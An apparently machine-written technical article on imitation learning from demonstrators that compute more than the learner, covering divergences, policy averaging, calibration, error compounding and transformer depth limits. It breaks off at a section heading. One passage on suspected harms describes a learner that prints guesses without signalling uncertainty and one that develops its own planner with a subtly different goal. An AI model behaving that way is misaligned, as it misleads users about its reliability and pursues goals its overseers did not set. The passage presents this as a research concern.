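# Imitating demonstrators who used more computation than the learner has

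## What it means to imitate a demonstrator that computes more

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model by example. Someone records what a competent agent did in many situations, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until it does much the same. The competent agent, or *demonstrator*, may be a person, a conventional program or another model. The model being trained is the *learner*. One common reason to train a model this way is speed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that programs that solve hard problems are often slow and need a lot of memory, while a trained neural network can answer in a fixed time whatever the size of the input.

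The training data usually contains the demonstrator's outputs but not the computation that produced them. If the demonstrator searched a million chess positions to choose a move, the learner is trained to produce the same move in a fixed amount of time, without the search.

Multiplication makes the situation easy to see. A demonstrator reads "347 × 268", types it into a calculator and writes 92,996. The learner trains on many such pairs of question and answer. In use it has no calculator and no scratch paper, and must write the answer in a *single forward pass*: the input runs through the network once, with no search, no written steps and no tools. ("Single" is slightly loose. A language model writes a number in pieces, or tokens, with one pass for each. What matters is that none of the pieces holds any working.)

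### Losses and distances

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, write it π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits the learner's policy so that the demonstrator's recorded outputs get as high a probability as possible. It does so by lowering the *log loss*, which for one example is

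−log π(a\*|s),

where a\* is what the demonstrator did. With natural logarithms, a learner that gives 92,996 a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.02 has a loss of 3.91. Only the recorded output enters the formula. Whether the rest of the probability sits on 92,995 or on 7 makes no difference.

Averaged over many examples, the log loss has a second reading. Let p be the demonstrator's distribution over outputs and q the learner's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out the identity: the average loss equals the entropy of p, which measures how variable the demonstrator is, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

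KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)].

The entropy does not depend on the learner, so lowering the log loss lowers this divergence by the same amount. This divergence is the *forward* KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the *reverse* KL, Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)]. Both are zero when the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, but when it cannot, they can rank two learners in opposite orders.

Suppose that in some chess position the demonstrator plays moves A and B 49.5% of the time each, and move C, a blunder, 1% of the time. One imperfect learner plays each move a third of the time. Another plays A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each.

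| | Learner that spreads evenly | Learner that commits to A |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The evenly spread learner has the lower forward KL, because the committed learner almost never plays B, which the demonstrator plays half the time. But the committed learner has the lower reverse KL, because the evenly spread one blunders with C in a third of its games. The calculator is an extreme case because it puts all its probability on 92,996. The forward KL is then the learner's log loss, and the reverse KL is infinite for any learner that gives any other number some probability.

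*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a 70% probability are right. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. If a learner answers every multiplication problem with ten candidate products, one of which is always right, and gives each a probability of 10%, it is perfectly calibrated but still bad at multiplication.

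*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another. The probabilities carry more information than the choice alone. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's example of a vehicle at a crossroads, behaviour cloning supplies only the label "turn right", while distillation can supply "80% right, 20% left". They distinguish the two methods for this reason, but language-model researchers also use the term "distillation" when a small model only learns to copy text that a larger one wrote.

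In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes an answer and the teacher model scores it token by token, so that training covers the learner's own mistakes. If the learner has wrongly begun an answer with "92,3", correct answers don't show how to continue. The teacher may not be much help either, since, as Song and Zheng note, a capable teacher can mislead after a wrong beginning.

### Who the demonstrators are

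The standard example is a chess engine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the strongest chess programs of the time as combining sophisticated search with evaluation functions that human experts had refined over decades. Such an engine might examine a rook sacrifice twenty moves deep before playing it. The learner sees the position and the sacrifice, but not the lines the engine examined and rejected.

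People also do more thinking than their writing shows. A mathematician may think for an hour and then write one line of a proof. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process, most of which is never written down. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that people took hours or days to write some of this text, but GPT-4 has to predict each word of it in a couple of hundred serial steps, or however many layers the network has.

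The essay also gives a stranger example, in which the demonstrator did hardly any work. Somewhere online there is probably a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. The model's problem is hard only because the product comes first.

A third kind of demonstrator is a model with tools. It writes a short program, runs it and reports the result. If the training data include the report but not the program, the next model learns to state results it has no means of obtaining. The calculator in the running example is a tool of this kind. In Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, the learner does have a calculator, with a small penalty for each use. If the learner is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies, it will still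 use the calculator only as often as that person did, which is too seldom.

Finally, the demonstrator may be a larger model, with more layers and weights, that does more processing per token without searching or writing anything down. In the scaling studies that Song and Zheng review, better demonstrators at first help a learner of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text, but beyond some point further improvement in the demonstrator can make the learner worse.

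### Seeing less, computing less, holding less

These cases mix up several handicaps, and one multiplication is enough to pull them apart.

Suppose a smudge covers the last digit of 268 on the learner's copy of the question, but not on the demonstrator's. Ten products are possible, from 90,220 to 93,343 in steps of 347. If all ten digits are equally common, the learner minimizes its expected log loss by giving each product a probability of 1/10, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. Later sections call this *policy averaging*. The learner has an *information gap* that more thinking can't close, because the question it sees doesn't include the missing digit.

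If the page is clean, the question fully determines the answer, but the network runs out of layers before it has worked out all the carries. It works out every digit except the middle one (92,?96) and puts a tenth of the probability on each of the ten candidates, so the loss is again 2.30. This is a *computation gap*, which more time, written steps or a calculator would close.

Or suppose the network has enough layers but too few parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns in training. A small network that must also handle grammar and geography may have room only for a rough method of multiplying, one that leaves the same middle digit undetermined. The loss is again 2.30, but this learner needs a bigger network. All three learners have the same loss on this question, so we can't tell from the loss which remedy each one needs.

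Theory has dealt most thoroughly with the case where the student has less information than the teacher. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term *imitation gap* for the discrepancy between the teacher's policy and the policy that such a student learns by imitation. A more recent robotics-style treatment, *RAIL* (2026), gives a sufficient condition for the gap to be zero: once the student's observation is known, the teacher's observation must add no information about the teacher's action. Multiplication meets this condition when the student can read all the digits, yet the student can still fail at it. The condition guarantees that some function of the student's input gives the right answer, but not that a particular network can compute that function, which is what the computation gap concerns.

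It takes an experiment to tell whether a learner fails for lack of computation or lack of parameters. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, to multiply four-digit numbers with no written steps. A network with six layers and 4.8 million parameters got 1% of products exactly right. When it could write out its working, it got 100% right. So 4.8 million parameters are enough to store a method of multiplication, and the network failed without written steps because it lacked something else.

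Putting a space between the digits was alone enough to raise the score without working to 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs. The researchers tentatively suggest that each space gives the network an otherwise unused position where it can prepare the next digit. They have not yet ruled out other explanations, such as better alignment of the columns.

In failures of this kind, the network could sometimes do the computation, but training on answers alone does not find the way to do it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) got a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers with 99% accuracy by adding a training signal for the running sums. A twelve-layer network with ordinary training failed. This is a good reason for caution about attributing such failures to depth. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny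 Transformers* (2026) does so for a six-layer model that had learned single-digit products and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but failed when it had to add up to nine terms in one step.

The easiest way to get a true shortage of parameters is to create one deliberately. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) trained progressively narrower networks to imitate a demonstrator network 64 units wide on simulated control tasks. They consider it typical in distillation for the learner to be unable to represent its demonstrator's policy.

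### From Atari games to reasoning models

Researchers have been training fast networks on the output of slow search for more than a decade. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) trained a network on the output of a planner based on *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which tries out many lines of play and counts how often it explored each first move. The planner took seconds to choose an action, while the network took a ten-thousandth of a second. In Space Invaders the planner averaged 2,354 points and the network 672, which still beat the 581 of DQN, the best real-time learning agent until then. It is unclear how much of the gap between planner and network was due to computation, because the planner also had access to the emulator's internal state, while the network received only the last four screens.

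Board games remove that ambiguity, since both sides see the whole board. Anthony and colleagues trained a network to play Hex by imitating a search, and the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to improve the search and trained on the result, a loop they named *expert iteration*. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by a similar loop from games against itself. Its network remained much weaker without search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated the finished program at 5,185 on the Elo scale with five seconds of search per move, and its network alone at 3,055. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning three games in four.

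With language models, the slow process is usually writing. A *reasoning model* writes out its working in a long *chain of thought* before it answers, and developers train smaller models on what it produces. Some of these learners copy the working along with the answer, so they can do the same steps themselves. Others copy only the answer, which is getting harder as demonstrators gain more from written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. It also finds that the length of task models can manage without such reasoning has been doubling only about half as fast as the length of software task they can manage with it.

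### Three suspected harms

A learner that falls short of its demonstrator will make more mistakes, but people who worry about the gap have a more specific concern.

A network that can't determine the third digit of 92,?96 may still assign perfectly calibrated probabilities to it. But when it has to write an answer, it picks a digit and prints, say, 92,396, in the same format the demonstrator used for the right answer. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that behaviour cloning trains models to guess like this without indicating that they are guessing.

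The learner may rely on *spurious heuristics*, rules that match the demonstrator on the training data for the wrong reason and fail when conditions change. Satariyan and colleagues cite a study which found that large language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules tied to ranges of input, and which found no mechanism for carrying.

The learner might also acquire the wrong goal. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that a flexible model that imitates a planner may develop its own planner that differs slightly from the original. For instance, a person plans over a limited stretch of time, and the model's planner might not have that limit. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and allows that such errors could be harmless.

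## What the training loss selects when exact imitation is impossible

When a learner cannot copy its demonstrator only because it sees less, an exact formula gives the policy with the lowest log loss, but the formula is only approximate if the learner also computes less.

### Averaging over what the learner cannot see

Weihs and colleagues consider a demonstrator that sees the full state s of its surroundings and a learner that sees only a part of it, f(s). Several states can give the same observation o, and the learner has to treat them all alike. Let p(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and q(a|o) the probability that the learner takes it after observing o. Suppose also that the learner can adopt any rule at all that turns observations into probabilities. Then the rule with the lowest expected log loss is

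q\*(a|o) = E[p(a|S) | f(S) = o].

The learner averages the demonstrator's policy over all the states that look the same to it, weighting each state by how often it occurs in training (*policy averaging*).

The proof is short. The expected loss is E[−Σ p(a|S) log q(a|f(S))]. Sort the states into groups that share an observation. Within a group q does not vary, so p enters the loss only through its group average, p̄, and the loss equals

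E[−Σ p̄(a|O) log q(a|O)], with O = f(S).

For each observation, this sum is again an entropy the learner can't change plus the divergence KL(p̄‖q), which is zero only when q = p̄. Since the learner can choose q separately for each observation, it can make all the divergences zero at once.

The average of several good policies can be a bad policy. In Poisoned Doors, an example Weihs and colleagues invented to show this, an agent faces four doors. Door 1 has a reward of 1 and opens with a code that never changes. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each round, has a reward of 2, and the other two have −2. The demonstrator knows where the 2 is, so it always earns 2. A learner that ignores the demonstrator can find the code by trial and error and then earn 1 every time. The imitator can't tell which door has the 2, and the demonstrator opens each of the three a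 third of the time, so the imitator learns to open one of them at random. On average it earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. With N doors the average is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows.

The imitator's log loss is ln 3, or 1.10. A learner that always enters the code has an infinite log loss, because it gives zero probability to everything the demonstrator does. So log loss ranks this learner, which earns 1, below the imitator, which loses 2/3.

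When Weihs and colleagues ran the task with a ten-symbol code (59,049 possibilities), pure imitation scored −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards alone, scored 0. Combinations of the two scored −0.17. A learner that starts by imitating must unlearn its habit of opening free doors and then find the code by chance. Their method, ADVISOR, which imitates only where the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's action, scored 1, the maximum.

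Averaging can also waste time. In their lighthouse example, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor that runs from −N to N, with the goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end, but the learner sees only i squares in each direction. The learner should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but imitation makes it step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. With N = 10 and i = 1, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end, compared with 9 if it walks straight.

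That calculation assumes that training covers all positions and histories equally. If the data held only the demonstrator's own walks, a learner with a memory would instead choose its first direction at random and then keep going that way, because the demonstrator never turns around. Half the time it would reach the wrong end, a situation that its training data never included.

### From hidden information to hidden computation

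Now suppose the learner sees everything but can't finish the calculation. Its layers reduce a question x to a summary g(x), perhaps the first and last digits of a product, and its final layer can turn any summary into any set of probabilities. The proof still works with g in place of f. The best such learner averages the demonstrator's answers over all questions with the same summary, and the part of the answer it failed to compute acts as a hidden variable.

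But the hidden variable isn't really hidden, so more layers, parameters or data may bring the loss on a product closer to zero, whereas no network of any size can get its loss on Poisoned Doors below ln 3. The environment determines f, but g results from training, so a network may treat two questions alike early on and distinguish them later. Distinguishing questions that come up often reduces its loss more.

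The proof also assumed that the learner could adopt any rule. A bounded network can't, and sometimes even the average is too hard for it to compute. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They took 32 cells, applied the update rule known as rule 30 four times, and trained a language model to predict the result with the first h cells of the starting row removed. The loss converged to h bits, as policy averaging predicts. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model tries all 2^h ways of filling in the missing cells (1,024 when ten are missing) and discards those that contradict the output so far.

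Finzi and colleagues also offer definitions that put computational limits into information theory. Let X be the questions in a dataset and Y the demonstrator's answers. Among all the programs P that assign probabilities to answers within T steps, take the one with the smallest

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y|X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. For this best program, the second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the answers that still looks random to a learner with T steps. The first term is the *epiplexity* (from "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure such a learner can extract. When the question fixes the answer, the ordinary Shannon entropy of Y given X is zero for any learner. The time-bounded entropy can still be large. For multiplication it is zero if T allows for long multiplication, and it may be well above zero if not.

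How much a learner with limited computation can learn from a demonstrator depends heavily on the function the demonstrator computes. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a 64-cell row of a cellular automaton after 48 updates, given the full starting row. Under rule 15, the loss fell quickly to its minimum. Under rule 30, it didn't fall at all, and the models predicted no better than chance. Under rule 54, it fell slowly throughout training. In all three cases, the starting row determines the final row, and the demonstrator does the same amount of computation.

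The extreme cases come from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell from random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time learner, this string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also prove that if one-way permutations exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a pair of strings can have more time-bounded entropy in one order than in the other. The list in Yudkowsky's essay that gives a product before its prime factors is an informal example of this difference.

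More computation usually lowers the time-bounded entropy and raises the epiplexity, but there is an exception with the cellular automaton rule 54. Models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Past a certain budget, a model that produced the intermediate rows one after another did better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. The likely explanation is that this model had learned the simple update rule, while the direct predictors had learned facts about the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. If so, a learner with too little computation may end up with a more complicated program than its demonstrator's.

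### When the probabilities can be trusted

A learner that averages perfectly is calibrated, because the probability it assigns to an answer equals how often that answer is right among the cases it cannot distinguish. A bounded network may not reach this average, so showing that it is calibrated requires a separate argument.

The log loss is *proper*, which means that if an event has probability v, forecasting v gives the lowest expected loss. This guarantees calibration only for a learner that can choose any forecast in every case. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which logistic regression, a more limited learner, is miscalibrated. Half the data points have label 0 and lie evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1 and lie evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, both labels are equally common.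 Logistic regression has to fit an S-shaped curve to this data. The curve with the lowest log loss gives label 1 a probability of nearly 80% at the point 0.9, where the true probability is 50%. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher.

Błasiok and colleagues then show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower the loss. Suppose a model's 70% predictions come true only half the time. Replacing 70% with 50% lowers the average log loss on those predictions from 0.78 to 0.69, so the model is not perfectly calibrated. A model can pass this test and still be far from the best possible predictor.

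There is also a version for models that are nearly calibrated. Let the gap be the largest reduction in log loss available from a smooth adjustment of the model's log-odds, and let e be the calibration error (roughly, how far the model's mistakes correlate with its own log-odds). Then

2e² ≤ gap ≤ 4e.

If no smooth adjustment saves more than 0.005 nats, for example, then e is at most 0.05.

Logistic regression fails because it can't adjust its own output. A deep network can make such an adjustment with an extra layer or two, and Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training finds these gains, though their argument for this is informal. The theorem covers yes-or-no labels, so it applies to a question such as "is the middle digit a 3?" but not directly to a whole written answer. The gap must also be small on new data. An older generation of image classifiers fitted small training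 sets almost perfectly but were still badly calibrated.

### A product with three missing digits

A stylised version of the multiplication example shows what a calibrated but limited imitator writes. The learner works out the first digit of 347 × 268 from the sizes of the two numbers and the last digit from 7 × 8 = 56. It can't work out any of the three digits in between, so for each one it gives all ten possible values a probability of 1/10.

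The learner's loss is 3 ln 10, or 6.9 nats. When it samples an answer, the full number is correct once in 1,000 times. The learner is still calibrated, because it gives each of the thousand candidates a probability of 0.1%, and each is correct that often on questions of this kind. But every sample is a definite number, such as 90,416, with no sign that the learner guessed it.

Developers often have a model produce its most likely output instead of sampling. This doesn't affect accuracy when all thousand candidates are tied. But suppose the learner can predict each missing digit slightly better than chance, giving 20% probability to one digit and spreading the other 80% evenly over the remaining nine. The loss falls only from 6.9 to 6.8 nats. If the learner is calibrated, a sampled answer is now right about once in 730 times, while the most likely answer is right once in 125 (0.2³ = 0.008).

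So the most likely output is more accurate, but someone who asks only for that output gets the same number every time and loses a sign that the learner is guessing. Sampling ten answers to the same question would give ten different numbers. The most likely output is also not a sample from the averaged policy. In Poisoned Doors, a learner that always takes its most likely action will open the same free door in every round, though it still earns −2/3 on average.

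### Other ways to measure closeness

Policy averaging follows from the log loss, and therefore from the forward KL. Other measures of closeness select other policies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does.

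Under the reverse KL, a robot that fails every time has a loss of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or 3.0 nats. A robot that slowly stacks the blocks in ten seconds has an infinite loss, because the person never takes that long. The robot that minimises this loss therefore fails every time. Christiano notes that the result is the same if the robot is trained to maximise the chance that it does the same thing as the person (5% for the failing robot, zero for the slow one), or to be as hard as possible to tell apart from the person.

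The forward KL doesn't solve the robot's problem. It is infinite for both policies, because neither ever produces a three-second success. If the robot very occasionally succeeded that quickly, both losses would be finite, but putting probability on slow successes still wouldn't reduce the loss.

The choice of divergence makes more difference when the learner can guess. Suppose the demonstrator's calculator breaks down at random on 5% of questions, and the demonstrator then writes "no answer". The learner still can't work out the three middle digits. Log loss trains it to write "no answer" 5% of the time and guess among the thousand candidates the other 95%, whereas reverse KL trains it to always write "no answer".

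| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that always fails | infinite | 3.0 |
| Robot that always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite |
| Learner that always writes "no answer" | infinite | 3.0 |
| Learner that guesses on 95% of questions | 6.6 | infinite |

In both examples, reverse KL selects a behaviour that the demonstrator rarely shows and the learner can do well. Whether that is good depends on the behaviour, which makes the robot useless but the arithmetic student honest.

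The result also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. If the comparison covers only whether the blocks end up stacked, a robot that succeeds slowly in 95% of trials and fails in 5% matches the person exactly, and both divergences are zero. But someone then has to decide to count stacking and ignore speed. Christiano mainly suggests maximising a score instead, either for the outcome or for how well a rater thinks the robot reproduced the intended behaviour, but would still like to repair direct imitation because maximisation has its own problems.

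In a later discussion of the essay, one reader asked whether the robot's handicap was physical or due to limited model capacity, and would have been somewhat surprised if capacity were a big issue. The reader also suggested using a distance that gives credit for near misses. Wei Dai replied that Christiano was mostly thinking of imitating an *amplified* agent, meaning a person helped by AI models. In that scheme, developers train a model to imitate the person and the helpers together, make the new model the helper, and repeat. The demonstrator improves every round, so the model must eventually run out of capacity.

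Christiano agreed about amplification and listed more ordinary reasons why a learner might miss the right policy, such as too little data or training that gets stuck, but conceded that not all of them would produce a robot that always fails. Dai's argument applies well to the demonstrators considered here, because a person with a calculator or a network with a search program is already amplified, and the learner falls short in the first round.

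### Errors that grow with length

The product of two numbers is a few tokens long, but a proof or a computer program may run to thousands. Whether imitation errors build up over an output that long depends on whether the learner could have matched the demonstrator.

If it could, length need not matter. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, D² = Σ(√p − √q)², taken over whole sequences. It is 0 when two distributions agree and 2 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is one of the |Π| policies that the learner can represent. Then with n demonstrations, log-loss training achieves

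D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sequence length H doesn't appear, though |Π| can itself grow with H unless the same parameters serve every step. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss in reward is at most 4D² times the largest possible total reward. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot, runs of 50 steps and runs of 500 showed the same shortfall in normalised reward.

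A computation gap breaks the assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that log-loss training then satisfies, up to a constant factor,

D² ≲ [log(|Π|/δ) + log W · log(1/δ)]/n + (H log W/δ) · D²\_best,

where D²\_best is the error of the best policy the learner can represent. The bound assumes that at each step the demonstrator's probability for an action is at most W times the learner's, whichever of its policies the learner uses. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. However many demonstrations it has seen, the learner may end up worse than the best policy available to it by a factor that grows with H.

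One of their constructions shows why. In a numerical example of it, answers are 100 tokens long and the learner can choose between only two policies. Policy A gets everything right except for one question in a thousand, on which it gives each correct token a probability of only 1/10. Policy B gets those rare questions right, but on another type of question, which makes up 23% of the data, it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

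Policy A makes mistakes on 0.1% of questions and policy B on 4.6%. But each of A's mistakes adds 100 × ln 10 = 230 nats of loss, so A's average loss is 0.23 nats, compared with 0.05 for B. Log loss therefore selects B, which is wrong 46 times as often. This happens because a wrong answer counts as one mistake regardless of its length, but its log loss grows with every token that the learner can't predict. If the answers were 22 tokens or shorter, log loss would select A.

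Without a limit on W, the result can be arbitrarily bad. A policy that is right almost everywhere still has infinite log loss if it assigns zero probability to even one action that the demonstrator sometimes takes.

A better training objective could avoid the growth in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a method that compares the learner's policies by the probabilities they give to whole sequences, and limits how much any one sequence can affect the comparison. In the example it selects A. In general, for sequences of any length, its error is at most a constant multiple of the best policy's error, plus a term that shrinks with more data. But the method requires finding the policy that does best in its worst comparison with another policy, which is impractical for large networks.

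Objectives that add up a loss for each token can't do as well in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem in which, if each step has its own parameters, any such method has an error larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to the number of tokens, H. This result is weaker than it seems because the best policy's error in that problem is 2^−H. For 100 tokens, even a hundred times that error is far too small to notice.

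They also show that, for a simplified class of language models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can do much better if learning parities with noise is as hard as cryptographers assume. This result doesn't rule out a factor such as the square root of H. It also doesn't apply when the learner receives the demonstrator's probabilities along with its choices, as it often does in distillation. In that case, mixing a little of the demonstrator's probability into the learner's during training removes the need for a limit on W, though the guaranteed factor still grows roughly in proportion to H.

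## Which computations a fixed amount of processing can learn

A network can fail to match its demonstrator because no setting of its weights computes the demonstrator's function, or because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it. More layers or written steps would solve the first problem but may not help with the second.

### What one pass can compute

In each layer of a transformer, many positions gather information from each other at the same time, but they read only what the layer below has produced. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of steps the transformer can do in one pass depends on its number of layers, regardless of the input's length. Widening the network lets it do more calculations in parallel without increasing the number it can do in sequence.

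Complexity theorists describe such machines with TC0, the class of problems that circuits of *threshold gates* can solve with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, calculating with numbers of about log n bits, can solve only problems in TC0.

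TC0 includes adding a long column of numbers, multiplying two numbers of any length, and telling whether a row of bits has an odd number of 1s. Fixed-depth circuits can therefore do multiplication in principle, though a particular transformer may not have enough layers for any of these tasks.

In a shell game, a ball lies under one of five cups in a row, and someone swaps two cups at a time. Working out where the ball ends up is probably outside TC0.

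| Positions swapped | Position of the ball |
|---|---|
| (start) | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |

Whether a swap moves the ball depends on where the ball was after the previous swap. A player who writes down the ball's position after every swap needs only one easy lookup each time, but a network that has to answer immediately must work through the whole sequence of swaps inside its layers.

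The network can reduce the number of rounds by merging neighbouring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about 20 rounds for a million swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the game. The five-cup game is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of layers proportional to log n. NC1 contains TC0, and a method with a fixed number of rounds exists for the five-cup game only if the two classes are equal. The four-cup game is in TC0. The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can play the five-cup game at every length therefore depends on TC0 and NC1 being different.

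Even if they do, the limit may be far away. A network that spent three layers on each round of merging could handle a million swaps with 60 layers. Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, seem to lack this shortcut. A method with only log n rounds would exist for that problem only if every efficient computation could run in parallel to the same extent.

Written steps remove the limit because the network reads its own output and continues from there. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, describe this as an increase in effective depth. The benefit depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that about log n steps add little. With about n steps and a slight change to the standard architecture, a transformer can solve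 any problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve in one reading of the input, including the cup game. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes T steps can imitate any circuit of T gates. They also showed, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a single pass can't even compute parity for all input lengths if the precision of the network's numbers stays constant as the input grows.

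### Parity from answers alone

The *parity* of a set of bits is whether the number of 1s among them is even or odd. Suppose the input has 64 bits and the demonstrator always computes the parity of the same 32, but the learner doesn't know which 32. A small network can easily represent the right rule, but finding that rule is difficult.

Gradient descent works when a slightly better rule gives slightly better answers, which isn't true of parity. A learner that has found 31 of the 32 bits is right on exactly half of random inputs, because the missing bit is 1 half the time and flips the answer when it is. This is the same accuracy as a learner that has found none of the bits.

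More generally, any two different parity rules are uncorrelated on random inputs. Kim and Suzuki use a bound that follows from this. Let N be the number of possible hidden sets and F a bound on the size of the model's gradients. Then the part of the training gradient that depends on the hidden set has a variance of at most

F²/N.

For 32 bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so choosing a different hidden set typically changes the gradient by less than a billionth of F. Rounding errors can easily hide a difference that small.

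Kim and Suzuki turn this into a lower bound on the error after training. They code the answers as +1 and −1, and assume an adversary adds a tiny error to every gradient. If the number of examples is exponential in the number of input bits d, then after any polynomial number of gradient steps the mean squared error is still almost 1, about the same as for a model that always outputs 0.

The bound is much weaker for realistic amounts of data. With d^(11+ε) examples, it shows only that training needs more than about d^(ε/4) steps. For 64 bits, d¹¹ is 2⁶⁶, which is more than the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. So the theorem explains the trend for large d but doesn't by itself predict what happens at 64 bits.

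The theorem is also limited to learners that receive only an average over the examples. Other algorithms can learn parity efficiently. Each example is a linear equation in the unknown bits, so Gaussian elimination, which combines individual examples, can solve for the bits with about d examples and d³ operations.

### What supervised steps change

Suppose the demonstrator now shows its working. It splits the chosen bits into pairs, writes the parity of each pair, then pairs up the results and repeats until one value is left. For the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, it writes 1, 0, 0, 1, then 1, 1, and finally 0, meaning even. Training penalises errors in each of these values.

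Each value depends on only two earlier ones, so the learner can find each pair separately. In ±1 notation, multiplying a value by the two it came from always gives +1, so over 100,000 examples the products add up to 100,000. For a wrong pair, the products mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a magnitude of around 300. The learner also has far fewer candidates to consider. The last value in the 64-bit problem has 4,371 possible pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 bits.

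Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update on somewhat more than d² examples makes a one-layer transformer nearly exact. During training, the network receives the true earlier values at each step, a method called *teacher forcing*. The result depends heavily on the network's design, which includes a fixed function that turns two values into their parity, so the network only has to learn which positions to combine.

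The experiments used four versions of this network, trained on 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. When the hidden set contained 32 bits, the version trained on answers alone never did better than a constant guess, although it ran through 31 internal steps before answering. Replacing these repeated steps with a multilayer transformer didn't help. The same kind of network solved the problem with teacher forcing, so training on answers alone had failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

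A third version was trained on the intermediate values but had to build on its own earlier outputs. It got some of those values right, but its final answers stayed at chance because an error at one level carries into every level above it. The fourth version had a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones carried information. It learned one level at a time and solved the problem.

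A demonstrator's working can therefore help a learner in two ways. Copying it gives the learner more computation at the time of use, and training on it provides easier targets. Bai, Pres and colleagues used only the second benefit when they trained a network on running sums but had it multiply without writing them out.

### Noise and demonstrators who reason differently

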